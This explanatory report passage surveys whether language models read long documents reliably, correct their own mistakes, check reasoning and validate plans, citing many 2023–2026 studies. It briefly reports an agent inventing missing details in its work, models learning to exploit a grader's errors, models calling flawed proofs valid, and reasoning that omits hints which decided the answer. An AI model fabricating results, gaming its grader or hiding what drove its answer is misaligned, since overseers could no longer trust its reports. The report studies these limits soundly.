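Code helped here too. When Zeng and colleagues let models write programs to call their tools, GPT-5.2's success rate at 128,000 tokens rose from 38.7% to 49.3%, and DeepSeek-V3.2's rose from 10.7% to 24.0%. A program can use a loop to request every page of a catalogue instead of stopping after the first. More elaborate software is not always better, though. Claude Opus 4.5's success rate fell from 34.0% to 26.7% inside Anthropic's own agent framework. On some tasks it handed work to sub-agents without giving them the tools they needed, and it later made up some of the missing details.

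### Long professional documents

Models can also fail when given a single document. *Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) describes questions that professionals wrote about real PDFs from their own work. The median document has 27 pages, and the longest, from construction, has 873. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 38.5% of the tasks on its first try and 48.7% within three tries. The model is given the document and has to answer in one reply, so these rates measure reading more than searching.

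They also depend on how Surge AI, the company behind the collection, chose its questions. Garre, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) report in *GDP.pdf* that a question entered a public set of 100 only if at least two leading models failed it badly, by giving a materially wrong answer, missing decisive evidence or inventing a claim. The best score on that set is 30.7%. Mehta and colleagues describe this rule as applying to the 100 public tasks, so it is unclear how much similar screening lowered the 38.5%. Neither figure estimates how often a model would fail on everyday paperwork.

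The marking is also strict, since an answer passes only if it meets every item on an expert's checklist, which averages about 11 items. On the public set, GPT-5.6 Sol met 82.6% of the items on a typical checklist but passed fewer than a third of the tasks, so a typical failed answer was mostly right.

Many of the errors are omissions. Kimi-K2.7, an open model, calculated monthly totals from only the first of four weekly timesheets, and in another task treated one of a machine's six seaming stations as the whole machine. Training can reduce such errors. After Mehta and colleagues trained the model on 1,465 similar tasks, its pass rate on the public set rose from 11.0% to 24.5%.

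### What a reader can check

Some errors are easy to catch. If an answer cites a page, a reader can open it and see that the vibration reading was 1.61. If the answer comes with code, a programmer can rerun it, and anyone who reads the last line can notice the missing subtraction that turned 51% into 151%. But rerunning the code won't reveal wrong labels, because the same labels give the same total.

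A quotation can also be accurate and still mislead. In the legal documents Garre and colleagues used, models usually cited a real clause, but not the one that governed the question. On insurance policies, they tended to stop before the exclusions. Looking up the quoted clause only confirms that the quotation is accurate, so a reader has to read the rest of the policy to learn that the clause does not apply.

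When a model reads a collection in pieces, skipped documents are easy to detect. A few lines of code can confirm that each of the 2,000 letters received exactly one label. It is harder to check whether a search agent missed anything important, because its log lists the files it opened, but someone would have to open the rest to find out whether they mattered.

Letters the pipeline misses are harder to find than letters it includes by mistake. If it reports 40 letters about fires, someone can read all 40 in an hour and discover that half are about something else. Any fire letters it missed are among the other 1,960. If a person reads 300 of those at random and finds none about fires, there could easily be as many as 17 fire letters among the rest. Missing that many may be acceptable for a monthly report, but not for a safety recall.

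Material can also go missing before the model starts work. When Guo and colleagues converted their PDFs to text, the software failed on 31,300 of 764,550 pages, or about 4%. They made sure that no question depended on those pages, but a company searching its own archive cannot do that. The model's answer would look the same whether or not the decisive page was missing.

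## Can a model find and fix its own mistakes when asked to look again?

A company that suspects its model has misfiled some letters can send each letter back with the label the model chose and ask the model to check the label. This takes one or two more calls per letter and needs no new software. Intrinsic self-correction is the researchers' term for a model revising its answer without outside information, such as search results or a hint that the first answer was wrong.

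In 2023, self-correction looked very promising. With methods such as Self-Refine and Reflexion, a model wrote an answer, critiqued it, and then used the critique to write a new answer. Scores rose in mathematics, programming and question answering. The researchers assumed that recognising an error is easier than avoiding one, which is often true of people.

### Where the early gains came from

Later that year, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) showed that some of these experiments had used the correct answers to decide when to stop. After each attempt, the software compared the model's answer with the answer key and prompted the model again only if the answer was wrong. Review could not lower accuracy under that rule, because the model never had a chance to change a correct answer.

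When the answer key was used to decide which questions GPT-3.5 should retry, its score on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. The model got up to two more tries at each question it missed. Since each question has five options, guessing at random among the untried ones would have fixed half of the errors and raised the score to about 88%. When the model had to decide for itself whether to change its answers, without the key, its score fell to 38.1% after one review and was 41.8% after two.

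Stronger models also became less accurate, though by a smaller amount. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, GPT-4's score fell from 95.5% to 89.0% after two reviews. Milder wording reduced the loss. When the prompt only asked GPT-4 Turbo to verify its answer and explain, its score fell by half a point. Huang and colleagues suggest that a request for critique acts as an extra prompt, which can lead the model away from an answer that was already its best.

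Other gains came from a poor first prompt. In one test, a model had to write text that used all the words on a list, and the review prompt explained the task better than the first prompt did. Review raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When Huang and colleagues put the fuller instructions into the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 in a single call, and review then lowered the score to 75.1.

Review also uses extra model calls, which could instead be used to generate independent answers and take a majority vote. On GSM8K, a majority vote among nine independent answers scored 88.2%, while a debate among three copies of a model scored 83.0% using the same number of responses.

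In a 2024 survey, Kamoi and colleagues found the same faults across the wider literature. In some experiments on removing offensive language, for example, researchers had not initially asked the model to avoid it. The survey concluded that the models' main difficulty was criticizing their own answers accurately, rather than acting on the criticism.

### GPT-4 as its own examiner

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested whether models can find and fix their own mistakes on puzzles whose solutions a short program can check. In Game of 24, the model must combine four numbers with ordinary arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, it must colour the points of a network so that no two linked points match. In Blocksworld, it must list the moves that turn one arrangement of stacked blocks into another. Mystery Blocksworld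 is the same puzzle with the names disguised.

GPT-4 proposed a solution, then judged it in a separate query. If it rejected the solution, its criticism went into the next prompt along with all the earlier attempts, for up to 15 rounds. The researchers then replaced GPT-4 as judge with a sound verifier. Finally, they dropped the criticism and asked only the original question each time, until the verifier accepted an answer. The table gives the percentage of 100 puzzles solved.

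| Task | One answer | GPT-4 judges itself | Verifier, right or wrong only | Verifier, with first error | Up to 15 fresh attempts, with verifier | Majority of 15 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | 28 | 6 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 40 | 14 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 68 | 42 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 4 |

Self-review lowered GPT-4's score on three of the four tasks, mainly because the model rejected correct solutions. In a separate test of its judgement on 500 colourings, it rejected 93% of the wrong ones but also 113 of the 118 correct ones. It passed only 30, and 25 of those were wrong. Overall, GPT-4 judged 72.4% of the colourings correctly, whereas rejecting all of them would have been right 76.4% of the time.

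In Game of 24, GPT-4 sometimes correctly calculated that an expression equalled 24 but still marked it wrong. When it criticised colourings of a network, it cited links that did not exist.

The exception was Blocksworld, where GPT-4 rejected only 15% of good plans and accepted 19% of bad ones. Self-review raised its score there from 40% to 55%, but a verifier that reported only "right" or "wrong" did slightly better.

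Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of the feedback matters little, and that most of the gain comes from having enough guesses and a sound verifier to choose among them. The majority-vote column supports the need for a verifier, because GPT-4 often produced a correct answer in its 15 attempts, but that answer was seldom the most common one. Their conclusion about feedback is too broad. In Blocksworld, pointing out the first error raised the score from 60% to 87%, compared with the 72% that GPT-4 reached with 25 fresh attempts.

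### The break-even condition

These results come from a model of 2023, but a piece of arithmetic behind them applies to any model. Review can turn wrong answers into right ones, and it can turn right answers into wrong ones. The change in accuracy is

(share wrong × chance of fixing) − (share right × chance of spoiling).

Accuracy rises only if the model fixes more wrong answers than it spoils right ones. At 50% accuracy, the chance of fixing a wrong answer only has to be higher than the chance of spoiling a right one. At 90%, there are nine right answers for every wrong one, so the chance of fixing a wrong answer has to be more than nine times the chance of spoiling a right one. That threshold rises to 19 times at 95% accuracy and 99 times at 99%.

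Suppose the company's model has labeled 95% of 10,000 letters correctly, and a review then fixes 40% of the errors but spoils 3% of the correct labels. The review would fix 200 of the 500 wrong labels and spoil 285 of the 9,500 right ones, lowering accuracy to 94.15%. Even a review that fixed every error would lower accuracy if it spoiled more than 5.3% of the right labels.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, states this condition and measures both rates for 29 open-weight models. Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K and Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, both fixed 35.0% of their errors. The 8B model started with 17% of its answers right and spoiled 19.1% of those, yet its accuracy rose by 25.5 points. The 70B model started with 89% right and spoiled only 5.4% of those, but its accuracy fell by 1.1 points.

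Across Zhang's tests, review lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on a test of causal reasoning. The wording of the request also mattered. Zhang tried five instructions with 11 models on BoolQ, starting from the same first answers each time, and all five lowered average accuracy. A neutral instruction lowered it least, while pressing the model harder to change its answer spoiled more answers than it corrected.

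Reviewing only the doubtful answers can limit the damage. Zhang trained small classifiers to predict when a review would help, using signals such as the model's confidence in its first answer. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, reviewing every answer cut accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, but reviewing only the selected answers raised it to 86.0%. On the causal test, though, the classifier for another model selected no useful reviews and missed a gain of 28 points. Zhang calls these results exploratory because the surviving records don't establish that every classifier was tested on entirely new questions. The method also requires a batch of already checked answers to train the classifiers.

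### Newer models on easier and harder checks

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, June 2026) reports more encouraging results from five models on six benchmarks. The clearest success was on logic puzzles that list conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The model has to set every letter to true or false so that all the conditions hold. Finding a solution can be very hard, but checking one only requires going through the conditions.

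Review removed about 66% of the errors on these puzzles, averaged over the models. Results were much weaker on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Stav and colleagues report the answers that review fixed and spoiled as percentages of all questions. The table converts some of these percentages into the rates that the break-even condition uses.

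| Model and test | Right at first | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, logic puzzles | 34.6% | 50% | 6% | +30.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, logic puzzles | 75.6% | 74% | 0% | +17.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Extra Hard (multiple choice) | 84.0% | 25% | 3% | +1.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Extra Hard (multiple choice) | 35.0% | 20% | 38% | −0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Humanity's Last Exam | 34.2% | 16% | 27% | +1.2 |
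| DeepSeek V3.1, Humanity's Last Exam | 13.5% | 17% | 63% | +6.5 |

When asked to look again at its answers to 161 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected 17 wrong answers (10.6% of all answers) and changed 15 right answers to wrong ones (9.3%). The net gain of two could easily be luck. The model was also more likely to change a right answer to a wrong one than to correct a wrong answer, and it came out ahead only because about two-thirds of its first answers were wrong.

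In a more extreme case, DeepSeek V3.1 gained a statistically significant 6.5 points after review, but it changed nearly two-thirds of its right answers to wrong ones. A model that starts at 13.5% on a multiple-choice test can gain by replacing its answers, even if it is poor at identifying which were right. A higher score after review therefore doesn't prove that a model found its mistakes.

The effect of review on Claude Haiku 4.5's answers depended heavily on the task. It changed 38% of its right answers to wrong ones on the multiple-choice reasoning tasks, but none on the logic puzzles. In the word game Codenames, where a player gives a one-word clue to several target words, it changed 98.7% of its clues on review and its score fell.

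Even the logic-puzzle result may be partly due to the prompts. The first prompt asked for an assignment that met all the conditions. Stav and colleagues were careful not to add facts about the puzzle to the review prompt, but they did add a method by telling the model to check each condition one by one. They also did not compare review with using the same number of calls for fresh attempts. The study therefore shows that a second pass helped on these puzzles, but not that it was the best use of the extra calls.

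### Why some studies are more optimistic

Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, concluded that self-correction brings substantial gains, especially on hard reasoning. They used their benchmark, CorrectBench, to compare a range of methods on seven tests. One method, Self-Refine, raised the average score from 18.6% to 40.7% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 75.1% to 81.8% on MATH, a set of harder mathematics problems.

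Low starting scores explain some of this optimism. GPQA questions normally have four options, so if the models saw those options, a score of 18.6% is worse than the 25% expected from guessing. The prompt for the first answer asked for little more than a final answer in a set format, while the Self-Refine prompt contained nine worked examples. Huang and colleagues had warned about this kind of weak first prompt. On GSM8K, the two best methods without outside tools raised the average from 86.5% to about 92%, but asking the models to think step by step raised it about as much.

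A low starting score may also explain the large gain that Zhang measured for Llama-3.1-8B. The model started at 17.4% on GSM8K in that study, but Tie and colleagues measured 81.6% for the same model on questions from the same test. Whatever caused the difference, the model could probably have avoided many of the errors it fixed on review.

Some of the CorrectBench gains are real, however. Tie and colleagues measured both rates in the break-even condition for Chain-of-Verification, a method in which the model writes questions that would test its answer, answers them separately, and then revises. On three difficult tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 40.8% of its wrong answers this way and spoiled 7.5% of its right ones. At those rates, review helps as long as fewer than about 84% of the first answers are right. A method that also searched for evidence fixed 47.1% and spoiled 4.5%, which raises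 the break-even point to about 91%.

Differences in starting accuracy account for part of the disagreement with the sceptics. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4 started at 95.5% on GSM8K. At that accuracy, even the better of these two methods would have lowered the score if its rates of fixing wrong answers and spoiling right ones had stayed the same. Most CorrectBench scores started lower, which left more mistakes to fix.

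DeepSeek-V3, which Tie and colleagues count as a reasoning model, gained little from self-correction on most tests. They attribute this to correction habits it had already acquired in training. The same arithmetic may also explain it, because the model started with 95.1% on GSM8K and 91.7% on a programming test, so it had few errors to fix and many correct answers that revision could make wrong.

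Reflexion, run without its usual tools, had the worst results in CorrectBench and cut the average on GSM8K from 86.5% to 67.6%. Tie and colleagues blame the missing tools. The prompt may also have contributed, because it includes a statement that the model's previous attempt was unsuccessful, which is likely to make a model change a correct answer.

### Finding an error and fixing it

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) separates self-correction into detecting that an answer is wrong, locating the faulty step and producing a right answer. Li gave three older models 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems, then tested these abilities on the answers each model got wrong.

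| Model | Right at first | Errors detected | Errors fixed in one review |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 17 of 30 | 5 of 30 |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 137 of 168 | 45 of 168 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 15 of 148 | 43 of 148 |

The models' rates of detecting their own errors did not match their rates of fixing them. Claude 3 Haiku judged only 10% of its wrong solutions to be wrong, yet fixed 29% when asked to verify and correct them. It may have fixed many of them by solving the problem again. GPT-3.5 detected most of its errors but fixed only about a quarter.

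Li calls it a paradox that DeepSeek, the strongest model, fixed the smallest share of its errors, and suggests that stronger models make deeper mistakes. GPT-3.5 mostly made calculation errors, which a second attempt can fix. DeepSeek more often misread the problem or reasoned badly about it, and a model that misreads a question once may well misread it again. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. DeepSeek made only 30 errors, so its true correction rate could be anywhere from 6% to 35%, and the models classified their own errors.

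A more serious limitation is that Li tested only wrong answers, so the study doesn't measure how many right answers would become wrong after review. GPT-3.5 could have reached its 82% detection rate by checking carefully or by rejecting nearly everything, as GPT-4 did with the colourings. DeepSeek repaired five answers, but review would erase that gain if it also made five of the model's 470 right answers wrong.

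The same limitation affects Li's best figures. In their best round of up to three, GPT-3.5 fixed 68% of its errors and Claude 3 Haiku fixed 61%. But these rates are for answers already known to be wrong. In ordinary use, nobody knows which answers to send back or which round to stop at.

Li also had each model identify the faulty step before trying again. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku did worse with these hints than without them, perhaps because they often picked the wrong step. DeepSeek did slightly better, fixing 8 of its 30 errors instead of 5, although Li writes that the hints hurt every model.

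Models may locate their errors more easily when their reasoning is divided into clear steps. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) describes a method in which a model writes its reasoning as separate steps, picks out the faulty one and tries a different path from there. With a verifier that accurately marked answers right or wrong, the method gained 20–40% over ordinary step-by-step reasoning. It still had a net gain when the model had to judge its own answers.

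### When checking is easier than solving

The studies agree most clearly that review works when checking an answer is much easier than finding it. Kamoi and colleagues give the example of listing politicians born in New York. Producing a good list is hard, but the model can then check where each person on it was born. Many tasks can't be split into simple checks like this.

Stav and colleagues looked for the same pattern within BIG-Bench Extra Hard, which contains 23 kinds of task. They had two language models rate how easy it is to check an answer to each kind. The ratings had a correlation of 0.65 with the average gain from review, where 1 would be a perfect match. Review raised scores by 13.4 points on puzzles about who is lying, but lowered them by 4.3 points on film recommendations and 3.4 on recognising sarcasm. Logic-grid puzzles gained the most, 16.2 points, although the models rated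 them harder to check than most. Tasks that needed more reasoning also tended to gain more, with a correlation of 0.54.

Self-correction depends on whether a particular model can check a solution more reliably than it can solve the problem, even when checking is easy in principle. A few lines of code can check a solution to a graph colouring problem or a true-or-false logic puzzle. GPT-4 was nevertheless very poor at checking colourings, while the newer models checked the logic puzzles well enough that they changed almost no correct answers to wrong ones.

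Self-review is therefore most dependable when the conditions are precise enough for a model to check one by one, but it is often least needed then, because a programmer can usually write a verifier that checks them without error. It is probably more useful for requirements that are simple to check but awkward to program, such as whether a reply to a customer answers each of the four questions in the customer's letter. Stav and colleagues did not test open-ended writing, so how well self-review works there remains uncertain.

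Self-correction is less promising for sorting the complaint letters. To check whether a letter belongs under "late delivery", a model has to read it and make the same judgement again, because no simpler test would expose a mistake. The second judgement is therefore mostly another guess. If 95% of the labels are already right, changing even a few hundred of them on that basis could easily make the sorting less accurate.

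## Has training models to reason taught them to check themselves?

Language models have often had little practice at rechecking their answers, because the examples developers use to teach them to answer questions are mostly polished solutions with no mistakes to correct. Developers also train reasoning models with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, and after each batch software adjusts it to make the successful kinds of attempt more likely.

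### Practice with an answer key

The Chinese company DeepSeek described this method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its model wrote 16 solutions to each problem. Ordinary software scored each solution by comparing its final answer with an answer key or running its code on test cases. Each solution's weight in training was its score minus the average of the 16, divided by their standard deviation. If four solutions are right, each gets a weight of about +1.73, and each of the twelve wrong ones gets about −0.58. Training then makes the model more likely to write solutions like the four right ones, including their reasoning, and less likely to write ones like the other twelve.

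This scheme does not reward rechecking for its own sake. But suppose the model makes the same mistake in all 16 solutions, and in four of them it writes "wait", goes back to the mistake and reaches the right answer. Those four get the positive weights, so going back becomes a little more common. DeepSeek did not teach its model to recheck its work, but as training went on the solutions grew longer and came to include checks and alternative approaches. At one point the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent, which the company called an "aha moment". The model's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

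This training depended on an external check. DeepSeek avoided using a language model to grade the reasoning problems, because a model in training can learn to exploit its grader's mistakes. Once in use, the model has no answer key and can rely only on the habits it learned in training.

A reward for right answers can also produce a model that never corrects anything. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) studied Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on the MATH problems. Before any training in self-correction, the model got 52.6% right on its first attempt and 41.4% after a request to correct itself. It fixed about 10% of its wrong answers but changed 30% of its right answers to wrong ones. Training it to imitate examples of corrections did not help much. One version still made more than a third of its right answers wrong, while another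 learned to make no meaningful changes and scored 55.0% on both attempts.

The SCoRe method trained the model in two stages. In the first stage, only the second answer earned a reward, and a penalty kept the first answers close to what they had been, so the model could not succeed just by improving its first answers. In the second stage, both answers earned rewards, with a bonus when the second improved on the first. After this training, the second attempt raised accuracy by 4.4 points, whereas before it had lowered accuracy by 11.2. A checker with the right answers marked every attempt in training, but in the test the model had to judge for itself whether anything needed correcting.

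### How often rechecking changes the answer

Reasoning models often reach an answer, then re-examine it and continue. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how this affects the final answer. They collected 3,427 reasoning traces from each of eight models on five sets of mathematics problems, and used a language model to find every point where a trace reached a possible answer. More than 90% of the passages between consecutive answers left the answer unchanged. In most models, fewer than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. The text after the first answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

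Rechecking was more useful than these figures suggest, because a model whose first answers are nearly all right has little to correct. When the researchers stopped one model, Qwen3-8B, at its first answer, its score on the easiest set fell from 97.4% to 94.4%. The reasoning after that point had therefore removed about half of its errors, although the program that decided when to stop may sometimes have stopped it too early. To break even at 94.4% accuracy, rechecking has to fix wrong answers at about 17 times the rate at which it spoils right ones. Many models fall short of that ratio when asked to recheck an answer, but this one exceeded it in its own reasoning. The count also leaves out mistakes that a model corrects before its first answer.

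Even so, training mostly improves first answers. Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. First answers improved by 7.7 points in the smaller model and 4.6 in the larger, while the contribution of later rechecking grew by only 0.1 and 0.3. They also trained models on sets of worked solutions, varying the share that contained a real correction from none to all. This share made no difference to how often the models corrected themselves.

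Changing course partway through a solution is not a sign of insight either. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, examined more than a million reasoning traces, mostly from small models, and found a change of approach in about 6% of them. The smallest model got 14.4% of mathematics problems right when it changed approach and 32.7% when it did not. Adjusting for the difficulty of each problem cut this gap to about 8 points, and the remainder may only mean that a model changes approach when its solution is already going wrong.

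The same model's score rose from 32.2% to 40.6% when the researchers ran each problem again with a prompt to reconsider, which they count as a success. The model corrected about 23% of its wrong answers and changed about 23% of its right answers to wrong ones, so its score rose only because two-thirds of its original answers were wrong.

### Planted errors and natural ones

Training has had a much clearer effect on how models handle planted errors. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Ken Tsui put the same wrong answer either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, then measured how often the model reached the right one. Across 14 non-reasoning models, accuracy was on average 64.5% lower, in relative terms, when the error appeared to be the model's own. This blind spot was small in reasoning models, and in some cases accuracy was slightly higher when the error appeared to be the model's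 own.

Tsui traces the difference to the training examples. In several standard collections, the median example contains no words such as "wait" or "however". In two large collections written by reasoning models, the medians are 30 and 170. The ordinary models were already able to correct the planted errors but rarely started to. Adding "Wait" after the error removed 89.3% of the blind spot. It raised the average accuracy of DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model, from 56.7% to 90.2%, almost the same as the 90.8% of its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1.

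However, some of the planted errors were as simple as 1 + 1 = 3. Tsui also collected errors that models had made themselves and presented them as the user's, and the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The habit of writing "wait" helps with slips a model can recognise, but not much if the model still has the same misunderstanding when it checks again.

This may be why reasoning models can still do badly when asked for a separate review of their answers. *Beyond Output Critique* (Rahmani, Wan and colleagues, 2026) found that four standard ways of requesting a review all lowered the average scores of o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Their average scores rose with a method that made them restate the task first.

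There is less evidence of a benefit outside mathematics and code. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) describes an open-ended task in which models had to supply test questions without copying existing ones. Reflection raised the pass rate, but 85% of reflection attempts repeated the same kind of failure, and reasoning models improved no more than others. Once, o4-mini mentioned the rule against copying in its reasoning and still chose an existing question. Sorting complaint letters is closer to this task than to a competition problem, because it has no answer key until someone has sorted some letters by hand.

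### When grading is easier than solving

A model's own check is useful only to the extent that it separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose 40% of a model's answers are right, and it keeps only the answers that pass its own check. If the check passes 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, about 86% of the answers the model keeps will be right. If the check passes 90% of both, 40% will be right, the same share as before the check.

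The generation–verification gap is how much better a model is at grading solutions than at producing them. The gap can close as the model improves, because its own checks miss a growing share of the mistakes it still makes.

Mathematical proofs are a demanding test of whether training can open such a gap. Many proof problems have no final answer to compare with a key, and even a right answer can rest on bad reasoning. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models rewarded for correct final answers often declared proofs valid despite obvious flaws. The team set out to train a model to grade its own proofs, written in ordinary mathematical prose rather than in a formal language that a program can check.

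The team gathered 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. A complete proof got 1, one with minor errors or omissions got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one got 0. The team then trained a second model, the verifier, to list each proof's faults and predict its score. The verifier's reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between its predicted score and the mathematicians' score.

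A verifier could earn that reward in full by giving a bad proof the right score, even if it cited faults that did not exist. So the mathematicians also graded some of the verifier's critiques, and the team used those grades to train another model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the faults were real and justified the score. Adding its judgement to the reward raised the average quality score of the critiques from 0.85 to 0.96, though the meta-verifier itself gave those scores.

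When the model had to write a proof and assess it in one reply, it still tended to call the proof correct even where the verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore based 76% of the model's reward on the proof and 24% on whether it assessed the proof honestly. The table gives the highest reward available in each case.

| Score the proof deserves | Score the model gives itself | Highest possible reward |
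|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A model that cannot solve a problem does better under this scheme by reporting that it failed than by presenting its answer as correct. It does better still by finding and fixing the faults before it finishes.

As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find, so the team ran the verifier many times on each proof and used the meta-verifier to confirm any fault it reported. In the last two rounds of training, this process entirely replaced the mathematicians in labelling proofs. In quality checks, its labels agreed well with expert judgement, but the verifier had originally learned to grade from human scores.

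The finished model could distinguish its better proofs from its worse ones. On 31 problems proposed for the International Mathematical Olympiad, it wrote 32 proofs for each, and those it rated highest scored well above the average, as judged by the trained verifier. For the hardest problems, it started with 64 proofs and 64 checks of each, then rewrote the best for up to 16 rounds, stopping when a proof passed all 64 checks. Human experts graded the results. The model fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90.

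The experts found that the proofs for the fully solved problems had passed every check, and that the model had usually identified the real faults in the others. This is good evidence that self-checking can work without an answer key at the time of use. However, it comes from only 24 problems in three competitions, and a fault the model cannot detect would pass all 64 checks.

Small models seem much less able to correct themselves. *More Yap Less Meaning* (Igitkhanian and Arakelyan, 2026) tested eight models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. After a wrong answer, the model saw the correct one, wrote itself a hint that was not supposed to give it away, and tried the question again with the hint. Accuracy rose by only 4.4 points on average, and reasoning models gained no more than the others. Just telling a model that it had been wrong and asking again added 2.45 points, so the hints themselves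 may have contributed about two. Longer hints went with smaller gains.

Igitkhanian and Arakelyan argue that a model that cannot find its mistake when given the answer is unlikely to find it without the answer. The argument is reasonable, but their test also required the model to explain the mistake without revealing the answer, which may be harder than solving the problem. The test also had a limit of 256 to 2,048 tokens, which is tight for reasoning models. The result does not hold for large models, since DeepSeekMath-V2 learned to find faults in its own work.

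### Reading the working

People who check a model's work by reading its reasoning usually assume that the reasoning led to the answer. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (*Reasoning Theater*, 2026) tested this assumption on DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. They trained a small program, called a probe, to predict the model's final answer from its internal calculations as it wrote. They also gave the unfinished text to another language model and asked whether the text had reached an answer yet.

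On fairly easy multiple-choice questions, the probe could often predict the answer almost from the start, long before the text gave any sign of it. When asked what "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 was internally over 90% confident before it wrote a word. It then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but its confidence didn't change. On hard science questions, the probe and the text reader improved together, closely for DeepSeek-R1 and less closely for GPT-OSS, so the written steps probably helped the models reach their answers.

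Signs of doubt, such as backtracking and sudden realisations, are only a rough guide to shifts in a model's internal belief. According to the paper's abstract, they occur "almost exclusively" where that belief shifts a lot. The reported figures support a weaker link, since these signs made up 2.0% of the steps in DeepSeek-R1's consistently confident workings and 4.5% in the rest.

The reasoning can also leave out what decided the answer. Researchers test for this by adding a hint to a question and checking whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. Chen, Benton and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models rarely mention the hint, according to *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026). The same paper cites a 2026 experiment by Mirtaheri and Belkin, in which a probe applied before the model had written any reasoning predicted its use of a hint as accurately as a language model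 that read all the reasoning.

Whether a model acknowledges a hint may depend on the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study of 445 logic puzzles by Cornish and Rogers, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. The paper also cites work in which three reasoning models were substantially more likely than ordinary models to acknowledge the influence of hints, though that work tested only one type.

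Suppose a clerk has written "delivery?" at the top of some complaint letters. The model might follow the note each time but mention only the customer's words in its reasoning. A supervisor reading that reasoning would find it sensible and would not learn that the labels came from the clerk's guesses.

Reading a model's reasoning is more useful when the reasoning is an argument that can be checked on its own. A proof is valid if every step follows, however the model came to write it. Similarly, if the model quotes a delivery date in its reasoning, the supervisor can look for that date in the letter. The supervisor still has to do this even if the model writes that it has double-checked the date.

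## Can models make plans of many steps that work?

A plan, like a proof, can be checked without knowing how it was written. A program can do the checking, so researchers can measure how well language models plan without relying on anyone's opinion. They have done this since 2022, and the results have changed a great deal.

### What a plan is and how a program checks one

A planning problem has a starting state, a set of actions and a goal. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the action can happen, and effects, which are the changes it makes.

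Suppose the company with the complaint letters has to send a customer a new kettle. The van is at the depot, the kettle is at the warehouse, and the goal is to have the kettle at the customer's house. The van can drive from one place to another if it is at the first and a road joins them. The driver can load the kettle if the kettle and the van are in the same place, and unload it if it is in the van.

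A validator is a program that replays a plan from the starting state. For each action, it checks that the preconditions hold and then updates the state. After the last action, it checks whether the goal has been met.

| Action | What the validator checks | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Drive to the warehouse | The van is at the depot and a road leads to the warehouse | Van and kettle at the warehouse |
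| Load the kettle | The van and the kettle are in the same place | Van at the warehouse, kettle in the van |
| Drive to the house | The van is at the warehouse and a road leads to the house | Van at the house, kettle in the van |
| Unload the kettle | The kettle is in the van | Van and kettle at the house, so the plan meets the goal |

If the plan left out the first action, the validator would stop at "load the kettle", because the van would still be at the depot. If it left out the last action, the remaining actions would all be legal, but the kettle would still be in the van. Someone skimming either plan could easily miss the fault.

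Researchers usually write such problems in a formal language called PDDL. VAL, a standard validator for PDDL, identifies the first action that fails and the precondition that was missing. Kumar and Cohen (2026), in *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners*, used this kind of feedback to improve a model's prompt. They had DeepSeek V3 find routes through two rooms on a grid. With the best of the usual prompting methods, only 59% of its routes stayed on the grid and out of the walls. They found the first illegal move in each of its practice attempts and added the correct options for that square to the prompt. After 60 practice problems, 89% of its routes were legal, and all of those reached the goal.

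A validator is a sound verifier, but only for the problem as written. If the road to the customer's house closed this morning and nobody has updated the problem, the validator will still accept the plan above.

### The claim that language models can't plan

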